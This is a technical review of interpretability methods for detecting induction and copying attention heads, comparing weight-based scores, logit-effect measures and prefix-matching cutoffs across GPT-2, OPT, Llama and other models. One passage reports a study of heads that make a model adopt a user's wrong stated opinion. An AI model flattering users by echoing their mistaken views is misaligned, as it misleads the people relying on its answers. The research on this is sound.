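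McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, provide evidence for this choice. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to, so they ran the test in reverse. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. On ordinary text, when the head attended strongly to a token, in 42% of cases that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed, which a top-one test would have counted as a failure. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of it, such as a plural or a capitalised form.

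The best-known test of this kind is the copy score from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Three heads, which they call name movers, attend from the final "to" back to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that position. They then converted the result into logits and recorded whether the name was in the top five.

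Each name mover passed the test on more than 95% of 1,000 samples, while the average head passed on less than 20%. The average head is a more useful baseline than chance. Chance would put a given token in the top five only about once in 10,000 tries, so even a mediocre head would look like an excellent copier by comparison. For two heads that write in the direction opposite to the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, and the heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

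The copy score covers only names, so it can't show that a head copies other tokens, but it is easy to adapt. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applies it to name movers over the course of training. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) lets the researcher choose which token should appear in the top five. If that token is the number after the one at the source position, the procedure tests for counting instead of copying.

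### Why raw embeddings are a poor input in larger models

M is calculated as if the head read plain token embeddings. Apart from layer normalisation, this is true in a one-layer, attention-only model. In a larger model, a late head reads a residual stream that many layers have already added to. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) says that its own weight-based method leaves out, among other things, MLP layers and layer normalisation, both of which the 2021 analysis also left out.

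Researchers can fold most of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights. The exception, as the TransformerLens notebook explains, is the division by each vector's own standard deviation. This multiplies each column of M by a different positive number, which can change the eigenvalue score. For example, if M is diag(3, −1), the score is 0.5, but if normalisation makes the second token's vector three times as long relative to the first, M becomes diag(3, −3) and the score drops to 0. For heads in the first layer, researchers can normalise every embedding in advance, but deeper in the model the factor varies with the context. The top-output test avoids this problem because multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change the order of its entries.

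The final normalisation, just before the unembedding, includes a learned shift that adds a constant to each token's logit, whatever the head does. In GPT-2 small, this constant is about 7 for a comma and almost −4 for the rarest tokens, so a test that includes the shift favours common tokens.

The first MLP layer matters more. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, and later heads seem to rely mostly on what the first MLP layer makes of a token. McDougall and colleagues ran the model on 3,000 documents and removed the raw embedding from the residual stream immediately after that layer. The loss should have risen if later layers needed the embedding, but it fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore replace W_E with the first MLP layer's output for each token, which they call the effective embedding:

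M = W_U W_O W_V MLP₀(W_E)

The 64 × 64 shortcut still works even though the MLP layer isn't linear. The MLP acts on one token at a time, so its outputs for the whole vocabulary form another matrix of the same shape as W_E. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) similarly adds the MLP output to the embedding and reports better results than with the embedding alone. Wang and colleagues take the input for their copy score from real sentences, so that input also includes whatever the first attention layer has added from the context.

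Another option is to compute the eigenvalues of W_O W_V without the embeddings. In the TransformerLens notebook, these scores for GPT-2 small correlate highly with those from the full circuit built on raw embeddings, apart from some unexplained outliers. But without the embeddings, a high score means only that the head writes back the directions it reads, which may have little to do with the logits. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, embeddings and unembeddings shared only some of their dimensions. A head could therefore pass a token's identity to later layers without raising that token's logit.

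Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their key and value weights. Each head still has its own output weights, and therefore its own M, but all the heads in a group read the same information from a position, so their copying scores are not independent.

For an induction head, even the effective embedding omits the coded copy of A that the previous-token head writes to the position of the induction target B. M therefore shows how the head responds to B, but not what its OV circuit does with the copy of A.

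M also covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, and later layers may use the head's output differently. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) warns that a head's output can decode as copying even if the decoded direction doesn't cause the model's behaviour. It therefore bases its causal claim on interventions in the running model. One test replaces the value vector at a name's first occurrence with that of a different name and checks whether the head's contribution follows the new name.

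## How is copying measured from a head's effect on the logits?

Researchers can also test copying by running the model on a text and measuring how the head's output changes the logits. The head then reads the real residual stream, including what earlier layers added, so researchers don't need a substitute such as the raw or effective embeddings. But the result depends on the text and on how the head spreads its attention over it.

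### From the head's output to a logit

The direct logit effect is the change in a token's logit produced by a head's output passing straight to the unembedding, without later layers. To compute it, take the vector h that the head adds to the residual stream at one position, apply the final layer normalisation, and multiply by the unembedding. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Since softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, the number for the induction target B means little on its own. The usual remedy is to subtract the average:

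direct logit effect on B = u_B · LN(h) − average over all tokens k of u_k · LN(h)

Here u_B is B's vector in the unembedding, and LN is the final normalisation.

The normalisation complicates this measurement because it divides the whole residual stream by its standard deviation σ, and the head's output is only one part of that stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) distinguishes two ways of handling this. The common shortcut, direct logit attribution, divides the head's output by the σ recorded in the actual run. The exact method subtracts the head's output from the final stream, recomputes σ, and compares the logits with and without the head.

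Here is an example with four tokens and a stream of four dimensions. Each dimension determines one token's logit, and the unembedding multiplies it by 3. All the vectors have mean zero, so the normalisation only divides by σ.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final stream with the head (σ = 3) | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| The head's output | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Final stream without the head (σ = 2) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
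| Logits with the head | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Logits without the head | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Effect by the shortcut (σ stays at 3) | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Effect by removal | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

The average effect is zero in both of the last two rows, so subtracting it changes nothing. The shortcut gives B an effect of 3. Removing the head gives 2, because σ shrinks and this scales up the contribution of the rest of the stream. Both methods show the head favouring B, whose probability rises from about 50% to 99%.

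The two methods can also disagree about the sign of the head's effect. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 10 to a token's logit before normalisation, and σ is 2 without the head. The head adds 1 and increases σ to 3. The shortcut gives +1/3, but the logit falls from 5 to about 3.7.

"Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time" measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the two methods differed by 49% of the typical size of the exact effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero. The average doesn't show how often the sign changes, but it is a good reason to give little weight to a small positive effect from the shortcut.

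### A ratio on unrepeated tokens

Olsson and colleagues built their copying test on the direct path to the logits. It works like this:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and run the model on them without repeating them.
2. Convert the head's output into its effect on each logit.
3. Subtract the mean and apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.
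4. Divide the amount by which the head raises the token it attends to by the amount by which it raises all the tokens in the sample.
5. Rescale the ratio to run from −1 to 1, and average over ten samples.

The paper reports that the ratio ranges from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended token. This doesn't fit the plain reading of step 4, under which the attended token's share of the total is 1 when the head raises only that token.

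The range does fit if the denominator counts the attended token twice, once by itself and once among all the tokens. The following formula is a reconstruction from the paper's wording, not something the paper prints. Let r be the amount by which the head raises the attended token, and S the total for all 25 tokens, including r:

ratio = r / (r + S)

score = 4 × ratio − 1

If a head raises all 25 tokens equally, S is 25r, so the ratio is 1/26 and the score is about −0.85, which is strongly negative even though the head raised the token it attended to. The plain share r/S, rescaled from its own range of 0 to 1, would give −0.92, so the result doesn't depend much on the reconstruction. It does depend on taking the mean in step 3 over the whole vocabulary, and the paper says only "the mean of the logits". If the mean is over the 25 tokens instead, all the differences are zero and the ratio is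 0/0.

Here are some other cases under the reconstruction, with all changes given after subtracting the mean:

| Change in the attended token's logit | Change in the other 24 | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| +2 | +2 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 1/4 | 0 |
| +2 | +2 each | 1/26 | −0.85 |
| 0 | +2 each | 0 | −1 |
| −2 | +2 each | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows show what the ReLU discards. One head leaves the attended token's logit unchanged and the other lowers it, but both get −1, the lowest possible score. A negative score therefore doesn't establish that a head suppresses the token it attends to. A head that spread its attention evenly and lowered the logit of every token in the sample might not get a score at all, because the ReLU would set every value to zero.

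At a score of 0, the attended token gets a third of all the raising, while an equal share would be 1/25, so 0 is not a neutral score. A head whose output is unrelated to the attended token would score about −0.85 on average. The eigenvalue copying score, by contrast, is near 0 for a random matrix.

Another problem is that the test uses text with no repetition, while the definition of an induction head requires copying on a repeated sequence. With nothing to match, induction heads tend to attend to the first token. Olsson and colleagues meant to put a start-of-sequence token there, as in the prefix-matching test, but say in a footnote that they left it out by mistake.

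An induction head may therefore spend most of this test attending to whichever random token comes first. The first position is a poor place to test copying, at least in GPT-2 models, where the norm of the residual stream is typically close to ten times as large there as elsewhere. A head that copies well from ordinary positions might not copy well from the first. Adding the start token wouldn't have been enough, because the head would then attend to that token, and whether it raises the start token's logit matters little. Repeating the sequence would give the head something to match.

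Later versions of the test aren't directly comparable. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT, follows the same general approach and includes pseudo-code. It uses 100 sequences of between 100 and 892 tokens, and treats the token with the most attention as the attended token. It applies a softmax to the head's logits first, so it measures raised probabilities rather than raised logits. It then compares the attended token only with tokens that have appeared so far, and leaves the result as a share between 0 and 1.

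In that version, the score is 0/0 for a head that raises the logit of every available token equally, and for every head at the first position, where the only available token is compared with itself. The working code presumably handles these cases. If the attended token gets half of the total increase, the OPT score at that position is 0.5, while the reconstruction of the original score gives 0.33.

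### Projections on repeated tokens

Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure to check whether two heads in GPT-2 small were induction heads. They drew 100 random tokens, wrote the sequence twice, and took the dot product u_B · h between each head's output h and the unembedding vector u_B of the token that should come next. They averaged this product for each head and checked whether the two heads were among the 20 that contributed most.

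This measure is closer to the definition, because the head has a real match to find and the target is known. It also keeps the sign, so a head that lowers B's logit gets a negative number. But it doesn't compare B with any other token, so a head that adds 3 to every logit gets the same score of 3 as a head that adds 3 to B's logit alone.

The dot product also omits the final normalisation. σ differs between positions, so a position with a large σ counts for too much in the average. In a footnote to a related experiment on names, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dot products aren't properly scaled. They tried ways of approximating the normalisation, which were complicated and produced similar correlations and plots. These results are reassuring for that experiment, but they don't test the scores on random tokens.

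Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, added the missing comparison. They had found attention heads that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer, and wanted to know whether these were just induction heads copying a repeated token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ran 30 sequences, each with a start token and a block of 50 random tokens shown twice. They calculated the same projection onto B, and compared it with the projections onto 512 random tokens that did not appear in the sequence:

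z = (u_B · h − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 512 comparison projections. A head that raises all tokens equally gets a z-score of 0. Because there is no ReLU, a head that lowers B relative to the comparison tokens gets a negative score, which distinguishes it from a head that treats B like the other tokens. Dividing h by σ wouldn't change z, because σ cancels, so this part of the normalisation problem also disappears.

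The z-score still does not measure the strength of the effect, and the comparison tokens all come from outside the sequence. Four invented heads illustrate both problems. The last column gives the reconstructed ratio for the same effects, with the block's 50 tokens as the sample and B as the attended token.

| Effect of the head | Dot product with B | z-score | Reconstructed ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
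| Raises B by 3; absent tokens vary around 0 with s = 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Raises B by 0.03; absent tokens vary around 0 with s = 0.003 | 0.03 | 10 | 1 |
| Raises every token in the vocabulary by about 3, with s = 1 | 3 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |
| Raises all 50 tokens in the block by 3; absent tokens vary around 0 with s = 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.92 |

(The table assumes that the other tokens in the block don't move in the first two rows, and that all 50 move equally in the third.)

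The second head has the weakest effect of the four but the highest z-score. It raises the odds of B by 3%, while the first head multiplies them by about 20. The fourth head raises the logits of all tokens that have appeared in the context, so it doesn't favor B over the other 49. The ratio detects this, unlike the z-score, because it compares B with exactly those tokens. However, the third row doesn't provide the values the ratio needs. A low prefix-matching score would often identify a head like the fourth, since a head that copies everything usually attends everywhere.

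Chen and colleagues call a head an induction head if it scores above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. This cutoff is relative, like Yin and Steinhardt's top 2%, so it can't show how many induction heads a model has. But Chen and colleagues wanted to show that the opinion heads weren't among the model's typical induction heads, and a relative cutoff is good enough for that.

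*The Readout Shortcut* (2026), which studies how small models use written arithmetic, also measures the direct effect on the target in repeated random sequences. It multiplies this effect by the prefix-matching score and calls the product the "induction score". The product doesn't show which half of the definition a head satisfies. A head that scores 0.9 for attention and 0.1 for logit effect gets 0.09, and so does a head with those scores reversed. The product also counts attention twice, because the logit effect already includes it.

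Those sequences contain only digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. This suits a study of arithmetic, but it makes the comparison tokens more important, because a head that raises the logits of digits in general will also raise B's logit whenever B is a digit.

### Copying in general, or raising this target

Whether a head copies whatever it attends to is a separate question from whether it raises the target token's logit on a particular input. The definition by Olsson and colleagues treats them as one, since it restates raising the attended token's logit as increasing the likelihood of B after A B … A. The two often occur together, but neither guarantees the other.

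The connection between them is easiest to see if we split the head's output by source position. Leaving out the normalisation,

u_B · h = Σⱼ aⱼ (u_B · W_O vⱼ)

where aⱼ is the attention to position j and vⱼ is the value vector there. The part in brackets is what the head would add to B's logit if it gave position j all of its attention. At B's own position, this part measures copying by the OV circuit. The attention then determines how much of it reaches the logits.

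Suppose one head's OV circuit would add 10 to B's logit at full attention, but the head gives B only 2% of its attention on this input, so it adds 0.2. A second head would add only 1 at full attention, but it gives B 80% of its attention, so it adds 0.8. Judged by direct logit effect, the second head looks like the better copier, although the first head's OV circuit is ten times as strong. Ignoring the first head would be a mistake if it attends strongly to repeated tokens in ordinary text but not in random sequences.

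*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the same point with a question about a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. The answer is the name "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 and has almost no effect on the answer's logit. Another gives it a weight of 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit. If all of that 1.3 comes from "Eiffel Tower", the second head would add about 16 with an attention weight of 1.

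A researcher can compute this number directly as u_B · W_O v_B, using the value vector from the same run, instead of dividing by a tiny attention weight. The copy score that Wang and colleagues used for name movers similarly simulates full attention to a name. They also plotted the attention that each name mover gave to a name against the dot product of its output with that name. The correlation was above 0.81 across 500 examples, as expected if the heads copy names and attention controls how strongly they do so.

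The opposite mistake is to credit a head with copying from the earlier B when its effect comes from somewhere else. Earlier induction heads may already have written B into the residual stream at the second A. A later head that attends to its own position and copies that information will raise B's logit without attending to the earlier B. It could get a high dot product and z-score. Its prefix-matching score would be low, but a head that divides its attention between the two positions could pass both tests even if most of its effect came from the wrong one.

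Gema and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing source positions. They add up a head's effect on the answer from the tokens in the relevant passage, then subtract its effect from the rest of the text, rescaled to the same length. In a test for induction, the relevant passage would be the single token B, so the score would be the effect from B's position minus the average effect from all other positions. This cancels anything the head contributes equally from every position, such as a general preference for common tokens.

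Their experiments suggest that the source position matters. They disabled heads whose effect on the correct answer came mainly from outside the relevant passage by replacing the heads' queries with an average, and the models still answered about as well as before. Disabling the highest-scoring heads instead destroyed performance in most of the six models they tested.

It is less clear how much measuring a head's output adds to measuring its attention alone. Gema and colleagues compared their score with an otherwise identical score based on attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, disabling the top 50 heads by logit effect reduced the answer score from 0.401 to 0, while disabling the top 50 by attention reduced it to 0.148. Disabling the heads ranked highest by logit effect also lowered the score more in two other models, and the two rankings performed about equally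 in another two. But in Gemma-3-27B, disabling the top 20 heads by attention left a score of 0.118, against 0.369 for the top 20 by logit effect. These tests used questions whose answers the model had to infer from the passage, so they aren't direct evidence about induction heads.

All these measures, like the tests on a head's weights, cover only the direct path to the logits. Gema and colleagues note that this could bias their scores towards late heads, because an early head can act mainly through later layers.

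### The check against eigenvalues

To check their ratio against the weights, Olsson and colleagues include an appendix plot of each head's copying score against the eigenvalue copying score of its OV matrix, and they report that the two correlate well. This is useful evidence because the eigenvalue score is calculated from the weights alone, while their copying score is calculated from the head's outputs on a few random sequences.

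But the plot covers only small attention-only models, where the eigenvalue score is easiest to interpret, and the text doesn't give a correlation coefficient. The ratio is therefore least well checked in larger models with MLP layers, where researchers depend most on a behavioural test.

Even in the small models, a correlation between the two scores doesn't show which cutoff separates copying from not copying. Two scores can be perfectly correlated and still have different neutral points, as these two would if the reconstruction is right. A head with an eigenvalue score of 0 could have a ratio score of about −0.85, so a cutoff at 0 would be much stricter for the ratio score.

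The two scores also share some weaknesses. Neither measures how strongly a head copies, so a head can get a perfect score on both even when its output is too small to matter. Neither requires a repeated sequence, so a head that scores well on both may still not raise the induction target's logit when a sequence repeats.

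## How often do prefix matching and copying disagree?

Researchers who score the same heads on prefix matching and copying find that the two occur together more often than chance would predict, but many heads score high on only one. The number of such heads depends largely on where the researcher sets the cutoffs. None of the studies below directly counts the heads that attend to the induction target without raising its logit.

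### Small models, GPT-2 and OPT-66B

Olsson and colleagues plotted prefix-matching and copying scores against each other for the heads in their small and full-scale models. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the link was strongest among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The pattern was clearer in the small models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes but had negative copying scores.

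These plots aren't a good basis for estimating percentages. The largest model has 1,600 heads, but its plot shows only 100, from a sample that favours heads with high prefix-matching scores. A positive copying score is also hard to get under the reconstructed formula, so some heads with negative scores may still copy weakly.

Wang and colleagues tested two heads in GPT-2 small, 5.5 and 6.9. Both were among the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 of 144 that contributed most to the logit of the next token. That second ranking uses the absolute size of the contribution, so a head that lowers the logit can also rank high. Two heads picked at random would both land in the top 20 only about 2% of the time. This is decent evidence that these two heads are induction heads, but weak evidence about how often the two properties agree in general, because the researchers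 had already singled out both heads for their role in completing sentences with names.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. A small group of heads, in layer 31 and above, had high prefix-matching scores. A larger group, mostly in layer 41 and above, had high copying scores. The paper concludes that a sparse set of heads can do both and calls these plausible induction heads, but it doesn't report how many there are. That number can't be worked out from the sizes of the two groups. For example, if 50 heads match prefixes and 500 copy, between 0 and 50 heads could do both.

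Prefix matching and copying seem to disagree for some heads, since any strong prefix matchers in layers 31 to 40 are in earlier layers than most of the strong copiers. But a head in layer 35 of this 64-layer model has almost 30 layers after it that could turn its output into a prediction, and the copying score wouldn't measure that.

The two OPT scores also come from different texts, because the copying test, like the original one, didn't use repeated sequences.

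### Seven heads out of 1,024

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both properties on the same repeated random sequences, for every head in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seven of 1,024 heads passed the 95th-percentile cutoff on both scores.

About 5% of the heads, or 51, are above the 95th percentile on each score. So roughly 44 of the 51 strongest prefix matchers missed the copying cutoff. If the two scores were unrelated, we would expect 5% of the 51, or about 2.6 heads, to pass both cutoffs by luck. Seven or more would pass only about 1% of the time. The same arithmetic for all three models looks like this:

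| Model | Heads | Above each cutoff | Above both | Expected above both if unrelated | Prefix matchers below the copying cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 51 | 7 | 2.6 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | 51 | 15 | 2.6 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | 34 | 5 | 1.7 | 29 |

In every model, especially Mistral, more heads pass both cutoffs than we would expect by chance. Even in Mistral, about 70% of the strongest prefix matchers miss the copying cutoff.

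The 44 heads in Llama that match prefixes but miss the copying cutoff may still copy. The cutoff is relative, so only the top 5% of heads, or 51, can be above it, however many copy. If 200 heads raised the target's logit, at least 149 of them would miss the cutoff. A head can therefore score well above zero, the neutral value, and still miss it.

The prefix-matching cutoff is relative too, and it may let in some fairly weak matchers. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that only about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or higher on prefix matching. Llama-3-8B is closely related to the model in the table and has the same number of heads, so 3% is about 31 heads. If the two models are similar in this respect, about 20 of the 51 "strong" prefix matchers give the target less than 30% of their attention.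 Many of those heads may well do little to favour the target in their output.

The copying score also doesn't measure a head's effects through later layers. Chen and colleagues tested 20 opinion heads in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. Five in Mistral and three in Gemma passed the prefix-matching cutoff, but none in either model passed the copying cutoff.

Heads with unremarkable direct copying scores can still have a large effect on the answer. The researchers took questions on which Mistral had adopted the user's wrong opinion, and replaced the outputs of the ten most influential opinion heads with the same heads' outputs from a run without the opinion. The share of answers that agreed with the user fell from 100% to 18.6%. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the five prefix matchers.

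### Moving the cutoffs

Olsson and colleagues published both scores for three heads in their largest model, which they chose because the heads seemed to do increasingly abstract kinds of copying:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

They count all three as induction heads. Cutoffs of 0.7 for prefix matching and 0 for copying also include all three. If we raise the copying cutoff to 0.5, the translation head drops out. If we then raise the prefix-matching cutoff to 0.8, we also lose the literal copying head, which is the best copier of the three. Raising the copying cutoff again, to 0.7, leaves no induction heads.

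The translation head's score of 0.20 is lower than the others, but under the reconstructed formula it means that the attended token gets about 43% of the total increase, compared with 4% if 25 tokens shared it equally. Olsson and colleagues noticed that when this head translates, it doesn't always directly raise the logit of the word it attends to. They guess that later layers process its output further.

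Cutoffs based on rank are just as sensitive. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, and the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3. This invented model gives about seven heads in the top 5% on both scores, the same as Llama. Now keep the 51 strongest prefix matchers fixed and move only the copying cutoff:

| Copying cutoff | Prefix matchers above it if the scores are unrelated | Above it with a correlation of 0.3 | Below it with a correlation of 0.3 |
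|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 26 | 38 | 13 |
| Top quarter | 13 | 24 | 27 |
| Top 5% | 3 | 7 | 44 |
| Top 1% | 1 | 2 | 49 |

The heads and their scores are the same in every row, but the share of prefix matchers that fail the copying test goes from 25% to 96%. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these figures aren't estimates for Llama. But they show that most of the 51 prefix matchers could be better copiers than the typical head even though 44 missed the cutoff. Counting how many prefix matchers score above and below zero on copying would be more informative, because zero has the same meaning in every model.

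### Including the later layers

A different way to measure copying is to change a head's output and see what happens to the model's final prediction. This includes whatever later layers do with the output. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, did this for every head in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each:

1. They ran the model on a sequence of random tokens followed by a partial repeat, which stopped just before a token we can call B. A model that continues the repetition should predict B.
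2. They replaced the first half of the sequence with other random tokens, so that there was no longer anything to match, and ran the model again.
3. In this second run, they replaced one head's output at the last position with its output from the first run.
4. They recorded how much this raised the probability of B, and averaged the result over many sequences.

In Llama-2-7b, this copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the induction target. The correlation was also statistically significant in the other three models. Differences in attention therefore account for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in copying between heads in Llama-2-7b. This means the disagreement between prefix matching and copying doesn't come only from ignoring later layers.

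It's hard to infer a number of heads from this correlation, because a few heads with very high scores on both measures can produce most of it. The copying score uses probabilities, so moderate effects barely change it. If B starts with a probability of 0.00001, a head that raises B's logit by 1.4 multiplies that probability by about four but adds only 0.00003 to the score. The attention measure also includes part of the OV circuit, because Feucht and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their plots.

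Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report a high correlation between prefix matching and a direct copying score, and give this as a reason for presenting only prefix matching in the main part of their paper. In their example training run, of a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model, both scores jump at about the same time. But each plotted score is the highest that any head achieves on that measure, and the two may come from different heads. The curves are good evidence that the model acquires both abilities together, but they don't show how many of its prefix-matching heads also copy.

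### Is prefix matching enough to choose the heads?

Crosbie and Shutova chose their heads by prefix matching alone. They argue that this is enough because high prefix-matching scores specifically indicate induction heads, while less relevant heads also tend to copy. They cite the study of OPT-66B as support.

In that study's pruning experiment, the researchers ranked the heads by their importance for 14 language tasks, removed the least important ones first, and added up the scores of the remaining heads. The total for prefix matching fell little until they had removed about 40% of the heads. The total for copying fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads must do some copying.

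If many heads copy, copying alone is a poor test for induction heads, but we still wouldn't know whether the heads that match prefixes also copy. In a model where 90% of heads copy, the few heads that match prefixes could still be among the other 10%.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same argument but misdescribes the experiment. The OPT researchers removed heads in order of task importance, but this paper says they removed them in ascending order of copying score. It reports that the total copying score fell almost linearly, which it takes to suggest that nearly all heads can copy. That conclusion would follow from the order the paper describes, because a straight line would then mean that all heads had similar scores. With the order actually used, the total would also fall in a straight line if only a tenth of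 the heads copied and they were spread evenly through the importance ranking.

Other papers also rely on the shortcut. As recently as November 2026, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* identified the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores as induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* offers some support for the shortcut, because it found that prefix-matching scores have a similar distribution on random sequences and on well-formed inputs. This is reassuring about the attention half of the definition, but it doesn't test copying.

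### What happens when the prefix matchers are removed

Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads matter when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In both Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, they took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average output on other text. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers.

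In one task, the model had to label a string of four letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. In another, it had to tell pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs such as "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). Guessing would give 50%. Here is the accuracy, in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% replaced | Random 1% replaced | Top 3% replaced | Random 3% replaced |
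|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Replacing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads removed most of its advantage over guessing on the letter task. The effects in InternLM2 were smaller but still well beyond those of replacing random heads.

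The researchers also measured how much better the model did on ordinary language tasks with ten examples than with none. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, replacing the top 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while replacing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. Most of the other tasks showed the same pattern, though a hate-speech dataset was the main exception in Llama.

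This is strong evidence that prefix-matching heads matter for learning from examples, but much weaker evidence about copying, which the experiments didn't measure. Accuracy fell when the heads' outputs were replaced, so something in those outputs was useful. A head may have raised the logit of the label it attended to, or it may have passed on information that later layers turned into the answer. The heads must have helped on balance, so it is unlikely that most of them were just suppressing the right label, though some may have been.

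A second experiment left the heads in place and blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking the top 3% of heads in this way reduced accuracy on the letter task to 58.7% in Llama and 61.2% in InternLM2. This shows that the heads need to read from those positions. Crosbie and Shutova say it confirms the specific role of both prefix matching and copying, but the block would disrupt a head that reads the right token and writes something else in the same way.

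In InternLM2, the block did even more damage than replacing the heads' outputs altogether (61.2% against 72.5%). The researchers take this as a sign of how much the heads depend on their attention pattern. Another possible reason is that a blocked head's attention weights still have to add up to 1, so the head attends to other tokens instead and may write misleading information from them.

Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge in a footnote that their scores are a proxy and that identifying a true induction head requires looking at its mechanism. The top 3% in Llama-3-8B is about 31 heads. If its scores are distributed like those Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at most seven of the 31 would pass both 95th-percentile cutoffs. The other 24 or more might copy less strongly, act through later layers, or not copy at all. Replacing the strong and weak copiers separately would show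 which of them the tasks depend on.

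## Which heads attend to the induction target and suppress it?

The few heads mentioned earlier that match prefixes but get negative copying scores are in two of the models Olsson and colleagues studied, which have 24 and 40 layers. The researchers list these heads among their unexplained findings, call them "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, and say they are not induction heads.

Because of the ReLU in the copying test, their negative scores don't confirm that they lower the logit of the induction target B. An anti-induction head, in the sense used here, attends to the induction target and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues introduced the name. (The term has a second meaning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" for attention from a token to an earlier copy of the same token, which is what a duplicate-token head does.)

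The best-studied candidate is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues explain its behaviour by a mechanism they call copy suppression, which doesn't require the head to compare prefixes.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Suppose GPT-2 small has to continue "All's fair in love and". The right answer is "war", but the earlier layers tend to predict "love", which is already in the text. Copy suppression then works like this:

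1. Earlier layers write a prediction of "love" into the residual stream at "and".
2. Head 10.7 forms its query from that prediction. The query matches the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to. The probability of "love" falls, and the probability of "war" rises.

McDougall and colleagues looked for this pattern in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which head 10.7 had the largest effect, which account for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, a token from earlier in the text was among the model's ten top predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten it suppressed most. In one example, the text mentions a tourist area in Beijing and later reads "A university in". The earlier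 layers predict "Beijing", but the next word is "Northeastern".

### The evidence from the weights

The evidence for the third step is strong. For about 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head suppresses most. In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. The tokens it suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their".

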